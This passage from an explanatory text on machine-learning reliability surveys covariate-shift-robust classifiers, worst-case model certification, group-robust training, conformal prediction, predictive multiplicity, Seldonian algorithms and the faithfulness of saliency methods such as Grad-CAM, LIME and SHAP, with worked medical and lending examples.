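On the first four datasets, the robust method has much lower log loss than logistic regression, but its accuracy is only one to three percentage points higher. Someone who always acted on the most probable label would have made almost as many mistakes with the robust method as with logistic regression. The robust method's advantage is that it rarely gives a wrong label a probability near 100%.

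The shift was artificial in most of these tests. For the digits, the researchers added noise to the test images. The abalone test comes closest to a real change of population, since the training cases were infant shellfish and the test cases were adults. There the robust model's log loss was far better than that of a confidently wrong model, but no better than assigning equal probabilities to each class, which a hospital could do without a model.

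Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, changed the game so that the players compete over the number of errors instead of log loss. This version was right 75.7% of the time on spam messages, compared with 72.4% for the best alternative, and it led by 1.2 to 1.8 points on three other datasets. The gains are modest, but training for accuracy seems sensible if a program will act on the top label without human review.

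### Asking for the right labels

A cautious model can prevent more mistakes if someone labels the cases it is unsure about. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which cases an expert should label next, usually those with the most uncertain predictions. This fails badly when the model is confidently wrong. After a few labels, logistic regression may put its boundary in the wrong place, and the algorithm may then keep choosing cases near that boundary and never choose the ones that would reveal the error. Lakkaraju and colleagues had to use a separate search to find these cases, known as unknown unknowns.

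Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart tested this on four small public datasets, including measurements of irises and features of banknotes, with 30 random splits of each. They looked at the first 20 labels, since a practical system would need to predict well before it had many. On the iris and seed data, logistic regression had a higher log loss at all 20 labels when it chose its own cases than when they were chosen at random. On the banknote data, choosing its own cases made it worse for the first ten labels. Importance weighting did not fix the problem.

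The robust learner did better than even odds from the start, and its log loss stayed lower than or comparable to every other method's. It also had the lowest error rate at almost every number of labels. This is better evidence of prevented mistakes than the kernel experiments gave, because the extra uncertainty led to new information.

The setting also favours the method, because the researchers already had all the unlabelled cases they wanted to predict and did not need to guess what cases in use would look like. On the *E. coli* data, with 20 randomly chosen labels, ordinary logistic regression did better than the robust model. All the datasets had eight features or fewer, and Ziebart (2017) listed effective active learning in high dimensions as an open question.

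### Object detection

The best-known result from this research, *ADA* (Behpour, Kitani and Ziebart, 2017), uses a different game to train a program to draw boxes around objects in photographs. The adversary moves the box in each training photograph, but the contents of the new box must have similar features on average to the contents of the original. Training on these boxes prepares the program for disagreement about where an object's edges are.

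When the program had to name the object and draw a box with at least 70% overlap, its average precision was 15.8 percentage points higher than the strongest alternative's 39.3%. On a second collection of photographs, with a looser standard for overlap, the gain ranged from 1.8 to 9.4 points, depending on which neural network supplied the features.

Kumar presents this work as preparation for unfamiliar conditions, alongside the example of a car that learns by day and drives by night. But the game contains no density ratio, and the experiments did not test a change such as day to night. They show that training against an adversary can improve accuracy, but they don't directly show that a detector would become less confident in the dark.

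### Estimating the density ratio

Robust bias-aware prediction depends on the ratio *r*(*x*), and Liu and Ziebart treated estimating it as a separate problem in 2014. A common solution is to train a second classifier to tell training cases from cases in use. If there are equally many of each, the ratio is the second classifier's probability for "training" divided by its probability for "use". For example, if an image has a one-in-six probability of coming from the training set, its ratio is (1/6) / (5/6) = 0.2.

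If the estimate spreads the training data too widely, unfamiliar cases look familiar and the guarantee fails, but if it fits the training cases too closely, almost everything looks unfamiliar. Rezaei and colleagues found that their results on some samples of a dataset about drug use were highly sensitive to the accuracy of the ratio.

The second error is especially likely with images. Zech and colleagues found that a network can easily identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. If such a network gave a new hospital's X-ray a 0.1% chance of coming from the training set, the ratio would be about 0.001, and a score difference of 3 would become a probability of 50.1%. The classifier would give useless answers for every patient at the new hospital, even if their lungs looked exactly like those in training, because the ratio depends on any difference between the images, including those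 unrelated to disease.

Liu and Ziebart's 2017 method reduces this problem by letting researchers state which features should carry over. It divides the features into groups called views. For a view that should carry over, it replaces *r*(*x*) with a ratio based on that view alone, which is usually closer to 1. A hospital could treat the appearance of the lungs as one view and the scanner's markings as another.

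The method was tested on news-style documents in several languages, with six categories. In one case, the model was trained on English and French versions and tested on German and French ones. Assigning equal probability to all six categories would give a log loss of 2.58. The basic robust method scored 2.44, so it had learned very little, while the version with views scored 1.88 and logistic regression scored 11.04.

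On the spam data, the basic method's log loss was 1.80, worse than the 1.00 for even odds, and views reduced it to 0.85. The 1.80 is surprising for a method meant to be cautious, but the theory assumes accurate ratios and training averages, and the experiment had only 100 training messages from which to estimate them. Views also bring back some of the risk the method was meant to remove, because someone has to decide which patterns will hold at the new hospital.

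Recent work focuses on estimating the ratio and proving what follows from the estimate. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) shows that a classifier trained with log loss can estimate the ratio well enough for importance weighting if researchers cap extreme values. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) addresses guarantees for neural networks that estimate the ratio, and argues that these guarantees must remain valid when developers keep adjusting the training as results come in, as they normally do.

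Doubly robust methods rely less on the ratio by combining it with a separate prediction model, so an error in one doesn't necessarily ruin the result. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) studies how much error remains with a finite amount of data.

### When the link itself changes

The guarantee covers only covariate shift, not a change in the relationship between features and labels. If the word "portable" on an X-ray is associated with pneumonia at one hospital but not at another, a model that relies on the word can be confident and wrong. If both hospitals use portable scanners equally often, the density ratio may still be close to 1, so the radiologist couldn't tell from the probabilities that anything was wrong.

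*Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) separates a change in the mix of cases (covariate shift) from a change in the link between cases and their labels. One part of its worst case gives more weight to kinds of cases with high loss, while keeping the link the same as in training. An additional term allows for a change in the link, and disappears when there is only covariate shift. But the size of that change is hard to establish from unlabelled cases, because two hospitals can have identical images and different diagnoses.

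Du and Wu (2021), in *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias*, use a different adversary. It chooses how likely each kind of case was to enter the training data, within a set distance of the researchers' estimate, but cannot change the labels. This guards against errors in the importance weights. One version needs no cases from where the classifier will be used, but assumes that similar cases had the same chance of selection and that this chance was never far from uniform.

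### Fairness and neural networks

A model that treats two groups equally on its training data may stop doing so when the mix of people changes. Rezaei and colleagues added a penalty to the game for differences in sensitivity between groups. The true labels are unknown when the model is in use, so they calculated the penalty with the adversary's labels.

Tests of the method used data on reoffending, credit, drug use and heart rhythm, with three strengths of artificial shift for each. The method had the smallest difference between groups in 10 of the 12 settings, and in four of those its error rate was also at least as low as the best alternative's. On the reoffending data, which came from the COMPAS investigation, the plain robust method did about as well, so the fairness penalty added little there. On the heart data, the method treated groups more equally but made slightly more errors.

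In *Distributionally Robust Learning for Uncertainty Calibration under Domain Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) train a neural network classifier together with a second network that estimates the ratio. The ratio sets the classifier's confidence separately for each image. On three image datasets, the resulting probabilities were better calibrated than those from ordinary training or from temperature scaling, which uses one confidence setting for all images.

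Wang and colleagues also had the network label new images and train on its most confident labels. Better confidence estimates helped it choose which labels to use, and accuracy on hard images rose by 6%. However, joint training adjusts the ratios to improve the main classifier's predictions, and Wang and colleagues accept that the adjusted ratios are no longer true density ratios. The theorem about entropy therefore does not directly apply to these ratios.

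### Reading and using a cautious prediction

A worst-case model is not necessarily interpretable. The simplest version has a readable score, so a doctor could see "score difference 3, ratio 0.2, probability 65%", but the ratio may come from an opaque network. The ratio also changes what the weights mean. For a patient with a ratio of 0.2, one more point of score has a fifth of the usual effect on the log-odds. A printed points table like the one for seizures would therefore no longer be enough to calculate the risk. Kernel versions are harder to read because their predictions depend on comparisons with the whole training set.

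Users can also misread the probability. A prediction of 51% may mean that the patient is unlike those in the training data, or that the patient resembles them but has mixed signs. More data from similar patients would help in the first case and might not in the second. Showing the ratio next to the probability would let a doctor tell the two cases apart.

When a program acts on a threshold, the threshold determines what happens to a case with even odds. A hospital that flags everyone above 10% would flag all its unfamiliar patients, and if only 5% of them were ill, radiologists would have 19 false alarms for each real case. A court that detained everyone above 60% would release all its unfamiliar defendants without a closer look. A safer rule would send any case with a low ratio to a person, whatever its probability. That prevents errors only if the person has time to examine the case and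 knows something that isn't in the model.

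## Can a model's worst behaviour be bounded before use?

Worst-case estimation changes how a model learns. A bank that wants to know how harmful a finished model's predictions could be for an applicant has to examine the model itself. Testing it on past applicants isn't enough, because the most harmful predictions may be about people unlike any of them.

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proves an extreme version of this. If a feature is zero in every test case, two models can give identical predictions throughout the test even though only one of them depends heavily on that feature. Once the feature varies, their accuracy can differ by almost 50 percentage points. If the models were short formulas, anyone reading them could see the extra weight on that feature. The two models were constructed for the proof, so the theorem doesn't show how often this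 happens.

### The largest disagreement with a trusted model

Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose searching for the case on which a new model disagrees most with a model that people already trust. The user supplies the new model *f*, the trusted reference model *f*₀, a set *C* of possible inputs, and a measure *D* of how far apart two predictions are. The maximum deviation is

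max over *x* in *C* of *D*(*f*(*x*), *f*₀(*x*)).

The reference might be a credit score that lenders have used for decades, a small decision tree that experts have checked, or the approved version of a medical device that its maker wants to update. *C* should include every conceivable case, however rare, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C.

The search returns the largest gap between the two models and the input that produces it. A large gap is a reason to examine that input, though the new model may be right. Both models could also make the same mistake, so a small gap is reassuring only to the extent that the reference model is reliable. A company could also choose a reference model that hides its new model's faults.

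### Additive models and trees

For two additive models, the search is easy. In this invented example, a bank compares an old and a new model of whether an applicant will repay a loan. The numbers are contributions to the log-odds, and both models have a constant of zero:

| Feature | Old model | New model | New minus old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt: low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Debt: medium | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
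| Debt: high | −2.0 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Preapproval: not requested | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preapproval: requested | +0.2 | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| Income: low | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Income: high | +1.0 | +1.1 | +0.1 |

The largest positive difference for each feature gives 0.5 + 1.3 + 0.1 = 1.9, and the largest negative difference gives −0.2 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.7. The maximum deviation is therefore 1.9, for someone with high debt and high income who requested preapproval. The old model gives this applicant a 31% chance of repaying and the new one 75%. In general,

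max over *x* of Σⱼ [*f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) − *f*₀ⱼ(*x*ⱼ)] = Σⱼ max over *x*ⱼ of [*f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) − *f*₀ⱼ(*x*ⱼ)],

and the same holds for the minimum. With 20 features of ten values each, the bank needs to check 200 differences instead of 10²⁰ possible applicants. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the same property to certify single additive models, replacing one search over all the features with a separate search for each.

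The shortcut works only if the features can vary independently within *C*. It also measures the gap in log-odds, and the largest such gap may not be the largest gap in probability. Raising the log-odds by 2 increases the probability from 0.2% to 1.8% when they start at −6, but from 27% to 73% when they start at −1. Terms for pairs of features make the search harder, because the bank has to consider both features together. Wei and colleagues left such terms out of their additive models.

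Trees are also easy to compare. Each leaf (end point) of a tree gives the same prediction to every applicant who reaches it. A tree with four leaves and a tree with five have at most 20 pairs of leaves to compare. The algorithm ignores any pair that no applicant could reach, such as a leaf for people under 30 and a leaf for people over 65. The largest gap between predictions in the remaining pairs is the exact maximum difference between the two trees. When the reference is a tree and the new model is additive, the algorithm finds the additive model's highest and lowest possible totals within each leaf and compares both with the leaf's prediction.

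A model's readable form can also guarantee some of its behaviour without any search. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built scoring systems for prisons in Catalonia, where a tool called RisCanvi has informed decisions about parole and sentence conditions since 2009. They restricted the signs of the points so that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's score. The guarantee holds for every possible prisoner, including those unlike anyone in the data.

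### Models that allow only bounds

A random forest of 100 trees with eight leaves each has up to 8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of leaves. The algorithm therefore goes through the trees one at a time. For the trees it hasn't reached, it assumes the worst leaf compatible with the choices so far, which gives an upper bound on the deviation. Any complete combination it finds gives a lower bound. It can stop at any time and report both bounds, and Wei and colleagues stopped it after two hours. On census data used to predict high incomes, the upper bound fell as they added trees to the forest, perhaps because averaging more trees makes the predictions smoother. This suggests that a model's behaviour may have a useful limit even when the model is too complex for anyone to read.

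If the user can only submit inputs and see the outputs, a guarantee requires an assumption about how quickly the outputs can change. Wei and colleagues show that the guarantee is better when both models consist of a few smooth pieces, as interpretable models often do. Even then, with *d* features, halving the guaranteed error takes up to 2^(*d*+2) times as many queries, which is 4,096 times as many for ten features.

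For neural networks, most existing methods check only small neighbourhoods around particular inputs, and they check one model instead of comparing two. A post-hoc explanation doesn't solve this. Suppose a bank fits a simple surrogate to its network and computes the surrogate's maximum deviation from the reference model. To limit the network's own deviation, the bank must add the largest gap between the network and the surrogate, and Wei and colleagues know of no explanation method that guarantees a limit on that gap. This makes Rudin's objection to surrogates more precise, because nothing limits how far the surrogate's output can be from the network's for a single applicant.

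### The mortgage case study

Wei and colleagues tested the method on US mortgage applications from 2018. Their reference model was a decision tree with eight leaves, which they assumed experts had approved. The new model, an explainable boosting machine without pairwise interaction terms, had an AUC of about 0.80, compared with 0.75 for the tree.

The largest disagreement in one direction involved applicants whose debt payments took more than 52% of their income. The tree gave them a low chance of approval, while the additive model gave them a high one, largely because they had requested preapproval. An expert might well side with the tree. In the other direction, the models disagreed about applicants with incomes below $28,500 who wanted to borrow the full value of a $120,000 home. The tree gave them the same 65% chance as the rest of a larger group. The additive model gave them a much lower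 chance, which seems more sensible.

On the census data, the search revealed a strange dip in one curve of another additive model. People who report investment losses on their tax returns usually have high incomes, but the model treated losses between $1,598 and $1,759 as a sign of low income. As with the asthma mistake, a person could have found this one by reading the curves, but here the search showed where to look.

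The maximum deviation of the additive and logistic models rose when the researchers allowed inputs that differed somewhat from those of real applicants, so checking only real applicants would have missed the largest deviations.

These examples show that the method finds disagreements worth discussing, but no mortgage experts took part, so we can't conclude that it prevents wrong decisions. The data recorded whether lenders had approved each application, not whether the borrowers repaid, so they also couldn't show which model was right about whom to lend to.

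### What takes its worst value

Other methods offer different guarantees, and users can easily confuse them because each involves a worst case of some kind:

| Method | What takes its worst value | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum deviation | The input | Compares the model with a reference, not with the truth |
| Group robust training | The group | Averages over the people within each group |
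| Conformal prediction | The process that generates the data | Averages over all patients |
| Range of viable predictions | The choice among equally good models | All the models may be wrong |

In the covariate-shift game, by contrast, the adversary chose the missing labels.

### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all cases, so a model can do badly on a small group without much penalty. Distributionally robust optimisation instead minimises the loss under the worst distribution in some set. In Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, the set contains every possible mixture of some named groups, and the worst mixture consists entirely of the worst-off group. Training therefore looks for

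min over *θ* of max over groups *g* of (average loss in *g*),

where *θ* stands for the model's parameters.

One test used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on artificial backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. Ordinary training gave 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% for the worst group. Group training with early stopping (ending training before the network fits the data perfectly) raised accuracy for the worst group to 86.0% and lowered the average to 93.2%.

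Early stopping matters because a large network can classify every training image correctly. Its training loss is then close to zero in every group, so group training has no worst-off group to improve. On a collection of celebrity photographs, group training without early stopping or a similar restriction reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group, no better than ordinary training.

A small group also limits what any training method can learn. In *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023) cite an experiment that discarded 97% of the celebrity photographs to make the groups equal in size. The worst group's accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 86.9% for the best method that used all the data. They prove that when groups overlap little, the worst-case excess error shrinks no faster than the inverse cube root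 of the smaller group's size. Halving this limit takes eight times as many cases from the smaller group, and extra cases from the larger one don't lower it. The theorem concerns the hardest problems, though, and on a language task, discarding data lowered the worst group's accuracy from 78.0% to 68.9%.

The main weakness of group training is that someone has to name the groups beforehand. A hospital that never recorded which X-rays came from portable scanners couldn't use it to protect healthy patients who had portable scans.

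### Conformal prediction

A conformal predictor returns a set of labels instead of one label, and guarantees how often the set contains the truth. The hospital first trains any classifier, then takes *n* held-back patients and gives each a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the true label. For coverage of 1 − *α*, it calculates

*q* = the ⌈(1 − *α*)(*n* + 1)⌉-th smallest score,

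set for *x* = every label *y* with 1 − *P*(*y* | *x*) ≤ *q*,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 patients and 95% coverage, *q* is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.2. A patient with a 90% predicted chance of pneumonia gets "pneumonia" alone, while a patient with a 60% chance gets both "pneumonia" and "healthy".

The guarantee holds because the score of a new patient from the same population is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores. This doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so an interpretable model has no advantage here. The guarantee can fail at a new hospital, where patients come from a different population.

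Even at the same hospital, 95% is an average over patients. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that coverage could be 0% for patients under 25 if it were higher for everyone else. If these patients made up 5% of the total, coverage would still average 95% as long as every other patient was covered.

For numerical predictions, such as a change in blood pressure, earlier researchers proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage for each individual without assumptions about the data. Any method that did so would give intervals of infinite average length for almost every patient, because it could never rule out that outcomes change abruptly for people exactly like that patient. Barber and colleagues show that even a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage for every subgroup with at least 10% of patients, requires intervals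 about as wide as those for 99.5% coverage overall.

A hospital can do better by choosing a few groups in advance and calculating *q* separately for each. At 95% coverage, each group needs at least 19 held-back patients. With fewer, the rank given by the formula is higher than the number of scores, so the set must contain every label. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes newer methods that come closer to individual coverage, including one that assumes the scores follow a mixture of distributions. With these methods, a hospital must still accept either a vague answer or an extra assumption.

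### When equally good models disagree about one person

A bank usually picks one model from the Rashomon set, the many models that fit about equally well. An applicant might reasonably ask what the others would have predicted. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, define the viable prediction range for a person *x* as

[min *g*(*x*), max *g*(*x*)] over all models *g* with loss at most *L*(*g*₀) + *ε*,

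where *g*₀ is the best-fitting model and *ε* is the extra loss the bank would accept. For logistic regression, an algorithm can find the range by forcing the model to give this person a particular probability, refitting everything else, and checking whether the loss is still acceptable.

With *ε* at 1%, predictions could move by at least 20 percentage points for 51.4% of people in a rearrest dataset, 35.3% in a breast cancer dataset and 95.8% in a sleep apnoea dataset. Yet switching to any one alternative model would have moved predictions that much for at most 5.4% of people in the rearrest data. Different alternatives affect different people, so a bank that compared its model with only one other could underestimate the problem. In the rearrest data, 98% of Hispanic people were affected, compared with 39% of African Americans.

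Readable models therefore don't remove this arbitrariness, but they can make it easier to measure. To measure it in a neural network, researchers usually have to retrain the network repeatedly and see what changes. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues did this with 1,500 medical imaging networks in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025). For each task and network design, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. Almost all the copies were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, but they disagreed on 1.2% to 50% of images, with the most disagreement on breast ultrasound.

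Lockfisch and colleagues recommend using several networks and sending an image to an expert when too few of them agree. Larger networks disagreed less when they were more accurate. But all the networks got some of the same images wrong, and a rule based on disagreement would miss these errors.

The Catalan study is more encouraging about how much simple models disagree. Two yes-or-no classifiers can disagree only when one of them is wrong, so if each is wrong 10% of the time, they disagree on at most 20% of cases. Singh and Castillo derived a similar limit for larger collections of models, and found that their scoring systems agreed substantially more than the limit required. They propose settling disagreements in the prisoner's favour, by giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. This rule misses at least as many future reoffenders as any single model does, and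 external audits had already criticised RisCanvi for missing too many.

### Algorithms that may return no model

In most of these methods, someone still has to decide whether the result is acceptable. A Seldonian algorithm, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, includes that decision in training. The user writes down a constraint, such as

|false negative rate for men − false negative rate for women| ≤ 0.1,

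and a maximum probability of violating it, such as 5%. The algorithm typically trains a candidate on part of the data and runs a statistical test on the rest. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

UMass' *AI Safety* describes a test using data from 43,303 university students. Three standard methods predicted grades from entrance exams, and their average errors for men and women differed by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, to the disadvantage of women. The Seldonian algorithms had to keep this difference within 0.05 with 95% probability. They met this requirement and always returned a model.

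With less data, refusals would be common. Suppose a classifier misses about 20% of ill patients of either sex, and the hospital can test it on 100 ill men and 100 ill women. To pass the 0.1 constraint above, the measured miss rates for men and women would have to be within about one percentage point of each other. With 1,000 of each, a difference of up to about seven points would pass. As with conformal prediction, the guarantee applies to rates in the population that supplied the data, and it covers only the harms that the user specified.

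### The cost of pessimism

A maximum can come from a case that could never exist. The census data records sex and family role separately, so a search that varies them independently will consider male wives and female husbands. Wei and colleagues found such combinations among their worst cases, though these features contributed little to the result. In other data, impossible combinations could dominate the result, and a bank would waste time on applicants who could not exist. Excluding them removes some of the method's main advantage, because the features no longer vary independently and the search no longer splits neatly into one small problem per feature.

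Group training has a more direct drawback, which is that it can lower average accuracy. In the celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the model did worst on blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training images. Group training with early stopping raised accuracy for the worst group from 41.1% to 88.3%, but average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 91.8%. In 10,000 similar photographs, that means about 40 fewer errors among the 85 blond men, but 300 more errors overall. A hospital might accept this if the rare group had a deadly disease and the extra errors were false alarms that a second test could correct.

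Developers can reduce this cost by restricting the adversary. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, consider a standard image classifier with an average error rate of about 24%, but about 80% for some categories. An unrestricted adversary would show it only the worst category, which no real user would do. They therefore minimise

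max over *π* with KL(*π*, *p*) ≤ *r* of (average loss when labels follow *π*),

where *p* is the mix of labels in training, *π* is the adversary's mix, and KL measures how different the two are. Setting *r* to zero gives ordinary training, and a very large *r* gives the full worst case. The training data can't tell a hospital which *r* to choose, since that depends on how much its future patients will differ from its past ones.

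## What do visual explanations show, and are they faithful?

Visual explanations are meant to help users decide whether to believe a particular prediction. A radiologist, for example, can't judge a model's prediction for one X-ray from a limit on the model's worst behaviour. Most visual explanations mark the parts of an image, or the features of a case, that mattered to the prediction. But methods define "mattered" in different ways, so two accurate displays of the same prediction can look quite different.

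### Gradients and Grad-CAM

The simplest heatmap shows how sensitive a class's score is to each pixel. If *y* is the score for "pneumonia" and *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i*, the program colours the pixel according to

heat(*i*) = |∂*y* / ∂*x*ᵢ|,

which is how fast the score changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. Such a map could reveal that the score depends on a label in the corner of the X-ray. But it only covers small changes. If the network is already so sure of pneumonia that fading a cloudy patch a little makes no difference, the patch gets almost no colour, even though removing it might reverse the prediction.

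Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, apply the gradient to a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. This layer consists of feature maps, which are coarse grids (14 × 14 squares in one standard network) that each respond to some kind of pattern. Let *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the value of map *k* at one square, *y* the score for the chosen class and *Z* the number of squares. Then

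*α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂*y* / ∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*),

heat(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)).

The weight *α*ₖ is how much the class score rises, on average, when the values in map *k* rise. The second line multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results, and sets negative totals to zero, since those squares probably belong to other classes. Suppose a map responding to fur has a weight of 0.5 for "dog" and a map responding to metal has a weight of −0.3. A square with a fur value of 4 and a metal value of 1 gets 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. A square with no fur and a metal value of 3 gets −0.9, which becomes 0. The program then stretches the grid to the size of the picture and lays it on top.

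Selvaraju and colleagues used these maps to find a mistake in a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The maps highlighted faces and hair, and the network was labelling several female doctors as nurses. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added pictures of female doctors and male nurses to the training data, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

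Grad-CAM maps can also show which objects a network confuses. In *Seeing through the Eyes of AI*, Stanescu, Mohr and colleagues (2026) use a headset to overlay maps from a related method on real objects. In their example, the map for a can of beans also highlights a similar-looking can of pet food.

A Grad-CAM map would not reveal a shortcut located in the same place as the real evidence. If a network recognised one hospital's scanner by the brightness of the lungs, the map would highlight the lungs and a radiologist would probably approve.

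### The husky and the flute

In Rudin's example, the heatmaps of one picture for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are almost the same, so neither explains why the marked area counts as evidence for its label. A network that was always wrong could produce the same maps. Rudin adds that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see that the map for a wrong label looks just as convincing.

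Grad-CAM does better when the objects are in different places. In a picture of a cat and a dog, its map for "cat" covers only the cat. But one of Selvaraju and colleagues' own experiments supports Rudin's point. They altered this picture imperceptibly until the network classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still marked the right places, which Selvaraju and colleagues present as evidence of robustness. But because each map describes the score for only one class, a user looking at the dog map couldn't tell that the network now gave "dog" almost no probability and scored "airliner" much higher.

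### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, works without access to the inside of the model. For an image, it first divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes many copies with randomly chosen patches greyed out and runs the classifier on each copy. Finally, it fits a linear formula *g* that predicts the classifier's output *f* from which patches are present, using only a few patches and minimising

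Σ *π*(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]², where *π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / *σ*²).

Here *z* is an altered copy, *D* is its distance from the original *x*, and *σ* sets how quickly copies lose influence as they become less like the original. The user sees the patches with the largest weights. LIME is therefore a surrogate of the kind Rudin criticises, except that it only has to match the classifier near one case. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest telling the user how closely it matches the classifier on the altered copies.

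For text, LIME removes words instead of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier labeled 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism category.

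LIME can't explain a classifier that labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, since the tint isn't in any particular patch. For the same reason, it would miss a classifier's reliance on the overall contrast of a hospital's X-rays. The altered copies are also a problem because an X-ray with grey patches resembles nothing in the training data, so the classifier's output on it may reveal little about how it treats real X-rays.

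### SHAP

SHAP, introduced by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payment among people who earned it together. It adds the features of a case one at a time, records how much each one changes the prediction, and averages the changes over every possible order. While a feature is absent, SHAP typically averages the prediction over that feature's values in other cases. In this invented example, a pneumonia classifier uses two features:

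| Features included | Predicted chance of pneumonia |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Cloudy patch | 40% |
| The word "portable" | 30% |
| Both | 80% |

If the patch comes first, it adds 30 points and the word then adds 40. If the word comes first, it adds 20 points and the patch then adds 50. The patch's SHAP value is therefore (30 + 50) / 2 = 40 and the word's is (40 + 20) / 2 = 30. Added to the starting 10%, they give the prediction of 80%. With 20 features there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so software has to use samples or shortcuts.

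The 30 points for "portable" would show that the classifier relies on the word. But SHAP values don't show how features work together. Another classifier might give 50% for the patch alone and 40% for the word alone, with the same 10% for neither and 80% for both. Its SHAP values would also be 40 for the patch and 30 for the word. For a patient with a cloudy patch and no "portable" label, the first classifier predicts 40% and the second predicts 50%, which could lead to different decisions.

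### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is an edited copy of the original that the classifier labels differently. A program looks for the copy *x*′ that minimises

distance(*x*, *x*′), with *f*(*x*′) on the other side of the threshold and *x*′ still a plausible X-ray.

If the edited image doesn't have to be plausible, the smallest edit that changes the label is often an imperceptible pattern like the one that produced the airliner, and the user learns nothing from it. If the plausible copy has the same lungs but lacks the word "portable", the classifier was relying on the word. However, the program shows only the smallest edit, so if erasing the word is enough to change the label, the user won't find out that the classifier also relies on a chest tube.

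Selvaraju and colleagues propose a related method that needs less computation and doesn't edit the image. They reverse the sign of the gradient in the Grad-CAM formula, so the map marks regions whose removal would make the network more confident in a chosen class. If the chosen class is "cat", the map for the picture of a cat and a dog should mark the dog.

### Why accurate methods disagree

Selbæk and Hammer note that explanation methods routinely disagree about which features drive a prediction. Disagreement doesn't always mean one method is wrong. Suppose a classifier flags an X-ray if it shows either a cloudy patch or a chest tube, and one X-ray shows both. The score is already at its maximum, so slightly fading either feature changes nothing, and both gradients are close to zero. SHAP gives each feature half the credit. LIME gives each a weight between zero and a half, depending on *σ*.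 A counterfactual image has to remove both.

All four displays describe the classifier correctly, but a radiologist who saw only the gradient map would have no reason to worry about the tube. Researchers therefore can't use disagreement between methods to tell which one is unfaithful. They have to compare each explanation with the model.

### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random numbers in 17 steps, working back from the output until none were left. After each step, they remade the heatmap and compared it with the original. If a map hardly changes, it can't be reflecting anything the network learned.

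Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers scrambled the network. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values while passing the gradient back through the network, produced maps that did not change however much of the network was scrambled. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map, failed in the same way.

Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. Scrambling destroyed the pattern of positive and negative values, but the outline of the bird in the test picture was still visible, because multiplying an image by random numbers still produces a noisy version of the image.

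In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, yet Guided Backprop still marked most of each handwritten digit as relevant. Some heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily approve a network that had learned nothing useful.

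*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the images. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both pass when it tests them on images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. An image with a single object may be a poor test because a map has little else to mark.

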